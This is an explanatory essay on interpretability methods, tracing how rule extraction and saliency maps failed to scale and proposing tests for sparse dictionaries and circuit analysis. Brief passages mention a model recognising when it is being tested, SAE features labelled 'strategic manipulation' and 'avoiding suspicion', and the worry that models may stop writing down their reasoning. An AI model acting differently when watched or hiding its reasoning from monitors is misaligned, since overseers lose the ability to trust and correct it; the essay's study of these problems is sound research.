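# What past failures of explanation methods to scale predict for sparse dictionaries and circuit analysis

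## What would it mean for an explanation method to fail at frontier scale?

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. Its earlier methods include rule extraction (restating a network as if-then rules), saliency maps (highlighting the parts of an image that mattered), LIME and SHAP (scoring how much each part of an input contributed to one decision) and probing (training a small classifier to read one property off a network's internals). Each raised high hopes, then disappointed in its own way as models grew. Much of the hope has since moved to two newer approaches, sparse dictionaries and circuit analysis. Whether they do better depends on how well they work on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in late 2026.

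### What is inside a network

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic. A language model first cuts its input into short pieces of text called tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. A layer multiplies those numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes them through a simple function, for instance one that replaces every negative result with zero. Suppose one unit of a layer, a neuron, receives the inputs 3 and 4 and has the weights 2 and −1. It computes 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2 and hands on the 2. The next layer does the same with the results of the layer before, until the last one yields a score for every token that could come next. (Language models also have attention steps, which move information between tokens, but these too are arithmetic with learned weights.)

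A network's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations change from prompt to prompt. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer while processing an input.

Anyone who holds the weights can print out all of these numbers, but making sense of them is harder, partly because nobody wrote them. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to make the output a little less wrong. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design this process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. These mechanisms can be odd. For example, a small network trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2) learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break numbers down into waves, instead of adding and carrying as a person might. The researchers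 who trained it worked this out only afterwards.

Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain a network by labeling each neuron with one concept. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that responds to images of both cats and cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them. This is geometrically possible because, although a space with n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. If networks use these extra directions to store concepts, researchers should not expect to find those concepts in single neurons.

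This picture is now in dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that neurons looked hard to interpret mostly because of weak tools and flaws in early network designs. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers rated how interpretable the neurons of a small language model were, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much larger open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of what the audit counts as neuron "poles" have one main function and only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also find neurons predictable and easy to describe briefly. If these results hold up, the parts of a network are far more interpretable than most of the field assumed. Researchers would still need to explain how huge numbers of those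 parts combine to produce one answer.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations that are true

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour produced after training, without changing the model. It appeals to companies because they can keep their strongest model and still get an explanation of its behaviour. The alternative is to build models that people can follow from the start, such as short decision trees, but these have not matched large networks at writing or programming.

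Sparse dictionaries and circuits are both post-hoc in this sense. A sparse dictionary is a large learned list of directions in activation space. The main kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries. Researchers call the entries features and try to name the concept behind each by looking at the texts that activate it.

A circuit is a set of model components, and the connections between them, that researchers credit with carrying out one behaviour. The aim of circuit analysis is similar to turning a compiled program back into source code, a comparison that *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes from a 2021 paper on transformer circuits.

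An explanation can convince people without being true of the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process that led to the output. They illustrate the difference with a hypothetical system that explains a language model's answers by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon trust the answers that come with sensible-looking highlights, and they make better decisions than they would without the system, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

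A user study showing that people do better with an explanation does not show that the explanation is faithful. Human ratings don't show this either because, as Jacovi and Goldberg note, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation. The difference between plausibility and faithfulness matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending alongside a plausible but unfaithful explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue.

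It is unrealistic to expect perfect faithfulness. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information and will differ from what the model does on some inputs. Critics can nearly always find such an input, and Jacovi and Goldberg think it has been unproductive to look for one and then reject the method. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, on which tasks and for which kinds of input.

### Three standards

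People who say that an explanation method "works" may mean any of three things. The weakest is that a lab runs the method on frontier models and acts on or reports the results. A harder standard is that the method does better on some task than baselines, which are simpler or less compute-intensive methods that a new one must beat to be worth using. The hardest is that it gives a faithful account of the model's computation. Meeting one standard does not guarantee meeting another, even an easier one. For example, a method could give a perfectly faithful account of some trivial behaviour and still lose to a baseline on every task anyone cares about.

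One recent method shows how far apart these standards can be. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One copy turns an activation into a few paragraphs of English, and the other is trained to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstruction but not for whether the text is true.

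Anthropic's researchers relied on these natural-language readouts when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model had answered an English prompt in Russian, and the readouts suggested that it had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian. This led the team to faulty training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. AI agents equipped with the readouts also beat baselines at finding the root cause of a misalignment that researchers had deliberately planted in a model.

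The method does not give a faithful account of the model's computation. A readout from a passage about a historical dynasty may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that such errors usually fit the passage's theme, and they advise relying on recurring themes rather than details. Even after training, the reconstructed activations capture only 60 to 80% of the variance in the originals. The readouts can still give an investigator leads to check by other means, but they are inadequate for someone who needs to know what the model computed.

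Labs may well settle for explanation methods that are useful but unfaithful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of network mechanisms but now gives more weight to work that helps safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A method can therefore spread through the industry even as a faithful account becomes less likely.

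### Four ways to fail as models grow

A method that does well on a small model can fail on a large one for any of these reasons:

1. Cost: the computing it needs rises too fast.
2. Size: the explanation becomes too large to read.
3. Faithfulness: the explanation describes less and less of what the model does.
4. Redundancy: a simpler method does the job as well.

Growth in a method's compute becomes a problem when it outpaces growth in the model's own. Needing more compute is not in itself a failure, since everything about frontier models takes more. A method that tests every pair of components must run a hundred times as many tests on a model with ten times as many components. Natural-language readouts take a lot of compute, but they run on copies of the model under study, so their compute grows roughly in proportion to what that model takes to run. Sharkey and colleagues recall that researchers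 already struggled to find attribution methods that scaled when image networks grew in the 2010s.

Suppose a full explanation needs one item for every thousand weights, which is an invented but modest figure. A model with a trillion weights then needs a billion items, and a reader who took in one per second, day and night, would finish in about 32 years. Researchers can shorten the list by merging items or dropping the weak ones, but each cut leaves out something the model does and makes the explanation less faithful. Developers of a method can often make its explanations either short or faithful, but doing both is harder. They can also ask an AI system to summarize the billion items. That may be the practical answer, but the summary is another explanation that could be plausible and false, so somebody has to check it.

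A method can become redundant for some tasks but not others, without getting any worse, if a simpler alternative matches it on those tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested plain neurons, which need no extra training or labelled examples, as a substitute for trained tools in open models. The neurons did about as well as trained methods at steering, which means pushing a model's behaviour in a chosen direction, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

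Competing methods can also get weaker with scale. Reading a model's written reasoning takes about as little effort as any method, but Lindsey reports a growing worry that it will reveal less as models learn to solve problems without writing down the steps.

### Three propositions for the end of 2028

"Will sparse dictionaries and circuits stay useful?" is too vague to forecast. Three narrower propositions, one for each standard, can turn out plainly true or false:

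1. Adoption: at the end of 2028, at least one leading lab has reported using a sparse dictionary or circuit method in the pre-release assessment of its strongest public model.
2. Comparison: by the end of 2028, a published test on a frontier model shows such a method beating probes, prompting and natural-language readouts at equal budget.
3. Prediction: by the end of 2028, a group outside the lab that built the model has shown that a circuit-level account predicts a frontier model's behaviour on most unseen prompts.

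Labs publish their pre-release assessments in long documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for instance, covers the model's ability to help with weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and the risk that the model itself acts against its developers' intentions. Sparse dictionaries have already appeared in a system card. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview from earlier in 2026, describes an SAE trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, with features labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", among others. Because this has already happened, the adoption proposition concerns a lab's strongest public model at the end of 2028, rather than whether any lab has ever used sparse dictionaries in this way.

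"Public" means open to ordinary customers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, available to all users as Fable but only to approved organisations as Mythos. An assessment of that model would count.

The report must also identify the method. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how Anthropic checked whether Mythos 5.2 recognised when it was being tested. An investigator "with interpretability tools" reviewed each transcript, and in 43% of them the tools linked that recognition to a choice the model made. These tools might be SAEs, probes or natural-language readouts, and only SAEs would count towards adoption.

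The comparison proposition is difficult mainly because "equal budget" is hard to define. A probe needs labelled examples, a sparse dictionary needs a large training run, and prompting (asking a model the question in words) needs neither. A fair test gives every method the same total of computing, labelled data and researchers' time, and counts the dictionary's training towards its total. Defenders of dictionaries can reply that one dictionary serves many tasks, so only a share of its training should count towards each. That is reasonable if the researchers name the tasks beforehand and publish the losses with the wins. The method has to beat all three rivals on the same task, and a win on a small model does not count.

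The prediction proposition draws on Sharkey and colleagues, who define understanding partly as using knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. It requires correct predictions on "most" prompts rather than all, because faithfulness comes in degrees. The researchers must fix a broad range of prompts in advance and derive their predictions from the circuit account without running the model. They must also predict better than a person who sees only the prompt, since anybody can predict a good model's answer when it is asked for the capital of France, without knowing anything about its circuits.

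Even clear success at predicting a network's answers would not prove an explanation correct. For example, the claim that the modular-addition network adds and carries would predict every answer but be wrong about how the network gets them. A circuit explanation is easier to disprove because it names components, which researchers can switch off to see whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

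A failure would also be ambiguous. If no outside group has met the test by the end of 2028, the method may have failed, or outside groups may have lacked the access to try it. Testingthewaters regrets that outsiders don't know whether Goodfire's findings about neurons carry over to the labs' own models, whose designs are secret.

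## Why did rule extraction stop at small networks?

Zhou's *Rule Extraction* (2004) traces the field to the late 1980s, when Gallant published a routine that turned a simple neural network into if-then rules, so that an expert system built on the network could explain its conclusions. Networks were often more accurate than decision trees or handwritten rules, but nobody could follow how they reached their answers. Researchers hoped to train a network and then restate what it had learned in a form that an expert could check line by line.

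Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) warned in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* that trained networks might never reach their full potential without some way of explaining them. The extracted rules were also supposed to be few. Thrun wrote in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* of compiling networks into "compact sets of symbolic rules".

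*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives a small example of rule extraction. A unit has five yes/no inputs with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and it switches on when the weighted sum exceeds 9. If inputs 1, 2 and 3 are on, the sum is at least 14 − 4 = 10, so the unit switches on whatever the other two inputs are. Two more rules complete an exact description of the unit: it also switches on if inputs 1 and 2 are on and input 5 is off, or if inputs 1 and 3 are on and input 5 is off.

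### Kinds of method and ways to judge them

Andrews and colleagues classified extraction methods partly by how much they use the network's internals. A decompositional method extracts rules for every hidden and output unit, then merges them into rules that run from input to output. A pedagogical method runs the network on many inputs and learns rules that reproduce the outputs, without using the internals. Some methods combine the two.

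They also proposed four criteria for the quality of the rules:

- Accuracy is the share of test cases that the rules classify correctly.
- Fidelity is the share of test cases on which the rules give the same answer as the network, right or wrong.
- Consistency means that rules extracted after separate training runs classify the test cases alike.
- Comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

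Fidelity in this sense is weaker than faithfulness, because it only counts matching answers.

### Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N rules

The obvious decompositional method takes each unit in turn and searches for every combination of inputs that is enough to switch it on. With n yes/no inputs there are 3ⁿ combinations, since a rule can require each input to be on, require it to be off or leave it out. Craven explains that the sign of a weight usually rules out one of those requirements, which cuts the number to 2ⁿ. For 20 inputs, the number falls from about 3.5 billion to about a million.

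Even a search that finishes can return far too many rules. Suppose a unit switches on when at least 10 of its 20 inputs are on. Any 10 inputs are enough, so a full list needs one rule for each way of choosing 10 inputs from 20, or 184,756 rules. For a unit that needs at least 20 of 40 inputs, the list grows to about 138 billion. Yet the first unit's behavior is simple enough to describe completely as "at least 10 of these 20".

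Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, built a method that looks for such "M-of-N" rules directly. They had seen the problem in earlier work by Saito and Nakano, who limited their rules to four conditions and still extracted more than 400 for one of a network's 23 outputs.

The networks that Towell and Shavlik used were unusual. They translated rules from the biology literature into a network, with units standing for the concepts in the rules, and then trained it on examples. One network learned to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. It read 57 DNA letters through 228 inputs and had about 3,000 connections. Their method then has six steps:

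1. Cluster: group each unit's connections by similar weight.
2. Average: give every connection in a group the group's average weight.
3. Eliminate: drop the groups that don't affect whether the unit switches on.
4. Optimize: freeze the weights and retrain the thresholds, to repair damage from the earlier steps.
5. Extract: write each unit as a rule with weighted conditions and a threshold.
6. Simplify: where possible, replace the weights with plain "M of N" conditions.

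In their worked example, a unit has seven connections, four of weight 1.1 and three of weight 6.1 after averaging. If its threshold is 11, one heavy input plus all four light ones falls short at 10.5, while two heavy inputs exceed it at 12.2. The light inputs never change the outcome, so the rule is "at least 2 of the 3 heavy inputs".

The extracted rules matched the promoter network on 99% of its training examples. On a second DNA task, finding the boundaries of the segments that cells cut out when making proteins, they matched on 93%. On new examples, the rules were about as accurate as the networks. One full set of promoter rules had nine rules, while a search for separate combinations produced more than 300. The rules also contained some biology, since the network had learned not to use a textbook hypothesis about the twist of the DNA helix. Towell and Shavlik admit that the rules are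 "somewhat murky", and several of them still contain weighted sums.

The rules agreed with the networks least often on the examples the networks got wrong, where agreement would have been most useful. They gave the same answer as the network on only 10% of the promoter network's errors and 31% of the errors on the second task. Because the rules did not reproduce most of the networks' mistakes, they could not explain why the networks made them.

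The method also needs a network that people understood before training. The names of the hidden units came from the biologists' rules, and the method assumes that training roughly preserves the units' meanings. Towell and Shavlik list this dependence as a limitation.

### Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoided this restriction by not looking inside the network at all. Their 1996 algorithm, TREPAN, produces a decision tree, a flowchart of questions that ends in an answer. It works as follows:

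1. Run the network on its training examples and use its answers, rather than the true ones, as labels.
2. Choose the branch whose growth could add the most fidelity. TREPAN multiplies the share of cases that reach the branch by the share of those on which tree and network disagree.
3. If the branch has fewer than 1,000 examples, generate artificial ones that meet all the conditions along its path, and label them by running the network.
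4. Add the question that best separates the network's answers. It can be an M-of-N question.
5. Stop growing a branch when nearly all its cases get the same answer, and stop the whole tree at a size limit, which was 15 questions in these experiments.

Suppose 30% of cases reach one branch, where the tree disagrees with the network on 20% of them, and 5% reach another, where it disagrees on 50%. Multiplying the two figures for each branch gives scores of 0.06 and 0.025, so TREPAN expands the common branch first. This order suits a summary but doesn't help someone looking for rare failures.

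The networks had one hidden layer with at most 40 units. The table shows Craven and Shavlik's results on examples held back from training. C4.5 is a standard program that learns a tree from the data without using a network.

| Task | Input features | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
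| Promoters | 57 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 64 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 15 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on all but promoters. Training a network and then extracting a tree from it was therefore worthwhile even for someone who only wanted a good tree.

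Craven and Shavlik concluded that TREPAN scales well to large networks. Computationally, this was reasonable, because TREPAN only has to run the network, so a bigger network mainly makes each run take more computing. But they based the conclusion on problems with at most 64 input features, and they noted that some domains may need very large trees to reach high fidelity.

### Pixels, embeddings and stacked layers

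An M-of-N rule is short only if many inputs have nearly the same weight, and it is useful only if each input means something to the reader. A DNA letter at a known position meets the second condition, but a pixel doesn't. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers, and a reader learns nothing from a rule such as "at least 400 of these 900 pixels are bright", even though it is short. If the rule is meant to recognise a cat, it may also fail when the same cat sits slightly further to the left.

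Language models turn tokens into embeddings, which are lists of unnamed numbers. Most extraction methods take yes/no or categorical inputs, so researchers would first have to divide each number's range into intervals, and every division adds conditions. If the weights also differ widely, they don't form natural groups that can be merged. The rule then just restates the original unit as a weighted sum of all its inputs.

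Stacking layers makes this worse. Suppose an upper unit switches on when at least 10 of 20 lower units are on, and each lower unit switches on when at least 10 of its own 20 inputs are on. Twenty-one M-of-N rules describe this network. Describing it as separate combinations of inputs would take 184,756^11 combinations, a number with 58 digits.

The 21 rules are a huge simplification, but they help only a reader who knows what the lower units represent. Towell and Shavlik took the names for those units from biology, whereas the units in an ordinary trained network have no names. Craven observed in 1996 that networks often spread one concept over many hidden units and use one unit for several concepts, a pattern that superposition was later meant to explain. Sparse dictionaries are partly an attempt to supply the names that ordinary networks lack.

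Researchers tried to extend decompositional extraction to deeper networks. DeepRED, from 2016, uses decision trees to extract rules for each layer and then merges them, and REM-D later refined this approach. According to *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021), both methods have exponentially growing running times. *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020), a survey, finds that the rules for a deep network's decision can become very complicated and that rule extraction is very hard to scale to complex input data.

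Much of the work on rule extraction had faded before modern deep networks existed, so failure to scale to them doesn't fully explain why the field shrank. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and found a burst of work in the 1990s followed by a decline, which they suggest may reflect reduced interest in neural networks generally.

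But researchers in the field had complained well before that. Craven judged in 1996 that existing methods lacked generality, scalability or both. Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998), in *Truth will come to light*, called for a consistent theory to replace a "disparate collection of empirical results". A year later, Craven and Shavlik (1999) wrote in *Rule Extraction* that nearly a decade of active research had made less of an impact than it should have. Fashion probably explains some of the decline, but not why so few of the old methods worked on deep networks once interest returned.

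### A hardness result and a dilemma

According to Zhou, Golea showed in 1996 that extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases. Every known algorithm for an NP-hard problem becomes impractically slow on some instances as the problem grows. This result concerns the worst case, so a heuristic may still do well on the networks people train. Extracting rules directly from data is also NP-hard in many cases, yet people routinely learn useful decision trees from data.

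Zhou's own objection is that, beyond a certain point, researchers have to give up some fidelity to the network to gain accuracy, or the reverse, so they must decide what the rules are for. Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. Suppose a network is right on 90 of 100 test cases. Rules with perfect fidelity copy its ten mistakes, so they are also right on 90. Rules that are right on 95 must differ from the network on at least five cases.

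He argues that researchers had confused two goals. Someone who wants an accurate, readable classifier can ignore fidelity, because the network is only a tool for finding good rules. But if the goal is to learn how the network works, researchers should ignore accuracy, and rules that do better than the network are a bad sign. By this reasoning, the low agreement on the promoter network's mistakes is a serious defect for someone investigating the network. It may be good news for a biologist, because the task has only two possible answers, so the rules were right whenever they disagreed with a wrong network.

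### What survived

Rule extraction lasted longest where a network's behaviour already has a compact form. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a summary forward, can learn to behave like finite automata, machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read symbols. An automaton needs only two states to track whether a string has had an even or odd number of 1s. Zhou cites work from 1992 and 1993 that extracted automata from recurrent networks.

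Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav returned to the problem in 2018, using the trained network to answer the queries of a classic algorithm for learning automata. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) describes how Murdoch and Szlam extracted rules from an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, in 2017. These methods don't carry over directly to transformers, the design behind today's leading language models, because transformers use all the earlier tokens instead of compressing them into a fixed-size summary as recurrent networks do.

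TREPAN's approach still makes sense for models whose inputs are a few dozen named columns, such as age or blood pressure, because it needs only the model's outputs. It also aims to describe the whole model. Of the 81 distinct methods that El Mekkaoui and colleagues count, 78 have this aim and three explain single decisions. Later tools such as LIME instead fit a simple model around one input at a time.

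### How rule extraction scores

Rule extraction does not meet the adoption standard, since El Mekkaoui and colleagues find that most of the methods suit only shallow networks. It did beat baselines on small problems. TREPAN's trees outperformed C4.5's, and M-of-N rules recognised promoters more accurately than rival rule-learning methods did. The M-of-N method came closest to a faithful account because its rules describe the network's own units, but it did so only in networks whose units had names from the start. TREPAN reproduces a network's answers and is not meant to describe its computation.

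Rule extraction stopped at small networks mainly because faithful rules for large networks would have been too long to read. The exhaustive searches and layer-by-layer methods required too much computation, but TREPAN had largely avoided this problem by 1996. Redundancy wasn't the main problem either, since extracted trees outperformed trees learned from the data. Extracted rules were less faithful largely because researchers had to keep them short, and a tree of 15 questions cannot represent what a large network has learned. Craven conceded that in difficult domains there may be no rule set that is both simple and close to the network.

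## What went wrong with saliency maps?

Rule extraction had trouble with photographs because a rule about single pixels means little to a reader. Saliency maps avoid this by scoring each pixel for how much it affected the network's decision and showing the scores over the image as a heat map. A doctor can check at a glance whether a network that reported pneumonia was responding to the lungs or to a label in the corner of the X-ray. Each map covers one decision on one image, so its size doesn't depend on the size of the network.

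### How a gradient becomes a picture

The simplest saliency map is a gradient. Let S be the score that a network gives to a class such as "cat", and let xᵢ be the brightness of pixel i. The map's value at that pixel is

Eᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

which is the rate at which the score rises as the pixel gets slightly brighter. Backpropagation, the procedure that works out the weight adjustments during training, can compute this rate for every pixel in one backward pass through the network.

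Suppose a small network reads three pixels with brightnesses 3, 1 and 2. One hidden unit doubles the first pixel and subtracts the second, which gives 5. A second unit adds the second and third pixels, which gives 3. Both are ReLU units, which output zero when their sum is negative. The class score is three times the first unit minus twice the second, or 15 − 6 = 9. A tiny increase in the first pixel raises the first unit by twice as much and the score by six times as much, so the first pixel's gradient is 6. Brightening the second pixel lowers the first unit and raises the second, and both changes reduce the score, so its gradient is −3 − 2 = −5. The third pixel's gradient is −2.

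Gradient maps of photographs tend to look noisy. Guided backpropagation produces cleaner maps by setting any negative gradient to zero when it reaches a ReLU unit in the backward pass. In the example, the second unit's gradient of −2 becomes zero, so the map no longer shows the third pixel, which had counted against the class.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score itself among the pixels. The first unit contributed 15 to the score of 9 and the second contributed −6. LRP passes each amount back to the pixels in proportion to what they fed into that unit. The pixels receive 18, −5 and −4, which also add up to 9.

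| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient | Guided backpropagation | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 2 | 1 | −5 | −3 | −5 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −4 |

The LRP scores here equal brightness times gradient. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) shows that a common version of LRP always reduces to this product in ReLU networks without added constants.

Several other variants became popular. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, which divides the image into a coarse grid. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. Nobody knew the correct map for a photograph, so researchers often favoured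 the methods whose maps looked best.

### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that if a map shows what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. They first replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a widely used image classifier. After each step they compared the new map with the original, by eye and with several similarity measures. They also randomised each layer on its own, and repeated the tests on small networks that classified handwritten digits or items of clothing.

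The second test shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. Networks trained this way memorised the labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on their training images, but did no better than guessing on new ones. A method that explains how images relate to their labels should produce very different maps for such a network and for one trained on the correct labels.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed both when the researchers randomised the model's layers and when they shuffled the labels. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same however many layers were randomised, and guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit after label shuffling. In integrated gradients and gradient-times-input maps, randomising just the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for or against the class, but the outline of the bird in the test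 photograph remained visible after many more layers were randomised. An analyst judging by eye could have mistaken these maps for real explanations.

An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, produces pictures very similar to saliency maps without using any network. Photographs in these datasets usually show one main object, which the label names. Any method that traces outlines will therefore trace the labeled object, and a viewer who expects an explanation will mistake the outline for one.

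Adebayo and colleagues explained why edges appear in saliency maps by analysing a single-layer network. The network slides one 3-by-3 filter over the image, applies ReLU at every position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine units around it are on. Across a clear sky the same units are on everywhere, so the gradient is constant. The pattern changes at the edge of a wing, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random. Methods that multiply by the input also let the image itself show through. A white digit on a black background stays visible even when multiplied by noise, because the black pixels stay at zero.

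### Does the verdict depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images may have caused some of these failures. If a picture contains only a digit, the correct map highlights the digit, and an untrained network may respond to the digit as well. The trained and untrained networks' maps will then match even if the saliency method works properly.

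Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks on which trained and untrained networks should respond to different things. In one, an image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the shape, both with 99% accuracy. Another task paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed the test, because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed visibly from those of an untrained network. Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation has to depend on the model, but they think the test may be too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods.

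Results on medical images were another reason for caution. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested saliency methods by randomising a network that detected pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. A method passed if randomisation changed its map more than maps of two different patients usually differed. Guided backpropagation passed and the plain gradient failed, the reverse of the 2018 result. On a second dataset, of pneumonia, both passed.

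Despite these two studies, guided backpropagation is still not safe to use on ordinary photographs. Someone who sees a bird-shaped map over a bird still can't tell whether the network has learned anything about birds. But a method's pass or fail applies only to the particular task, network and pass mark used. Researchers still use the check routinely. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, runs it on a newer kind of image network. Others have since adapted it to sparse dictionaries.

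### Finding disease in chest X-rays

Hospitals might reasonably use a map that fails such tests if it reliably highlights the diseased area. Arun and colleagues compared eight saliency methods with networks trained to locate disease, using X-rays on which the diseased areas were already marked. They also included a crude baseline, an "average mask" that highlights the same area for every patient, based on where disease usually appears in the dataset. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are higher for maps that cover more of the diseased pixels and fewer of the others.

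| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients but scores whole regions, was the only method to do significantly better than the average mask. But it failed the randomisation test on both datasets, so the most useful maps were among the least sensitive to what the network had learned. The comparison with the specialised networks is a little unfair, because they need expensive training images on which somebody has marked the disease, while saliency methods need only a label for the whole image.

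*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods with radiologists on ten conditions. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of radiologists drew outlines for comparison. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods. In the preprint, its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 27% worse than the radiologists', and its single brightest point landed inside the outline 29% less often. Its overlap was better than the radiologists' for two conditions but 76% worse for lung lesions.

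Low resolution was part of the problem. Grad-CAM's 14 by 14 grid was stretched over an image about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell was roughly 143 pixels on a side. The maps were worst for small or oddly shaped areas of disease. Grad-CAM has also done badly in more recent tests. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist reviewed 150 Grad-CAM maps generated from a conventional network's analysis of three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted the correct slice, and none pointed to the core of the lesion.

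These studies measure usefulness better than they measure faithfulness. Saporta and colleagues point out that a map highlighting the wrong area may misrepresent a sound network, or it may correctly show that the network relies on something irrelevant, which is what saliency maps are supposed to catch. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which suggests a collapsed lung because doctors use such tubes to treat one. A faithful map might highlight the tube and receive a lower score as a result.

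### Looking for a flaw nobody has described

To separate these explanations, researchers need networks whose flaws they already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, created such networks deliberately. They trained a network to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after pasting a hospital tag onto every X-ray of a child below puberty. They counted a network as flawed if adding the tag to other X-rays changed its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. They also tried a striped pattern and a blurred background, and repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

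When the X-ray contained a tag, the maps highlighted it. On the bone-age task, their similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But maps from a normal network that did not use the tag scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same ideal map, so an engineer could easily conclude that a sound network was flawed. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

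The flaw is harder to detect for an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at X-rays without one. For three of the four methods, maps from the flawed and normal networks had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, but the engineer has no normal network to compare with. Even with one, the difference wouldn't reveal its cause, because maps from separately trained networks of the same design can differ this much. In Arun and colleagues' pneumothorax tests, SmoothGrad maps from two such networks had a similarity of only 0.18.

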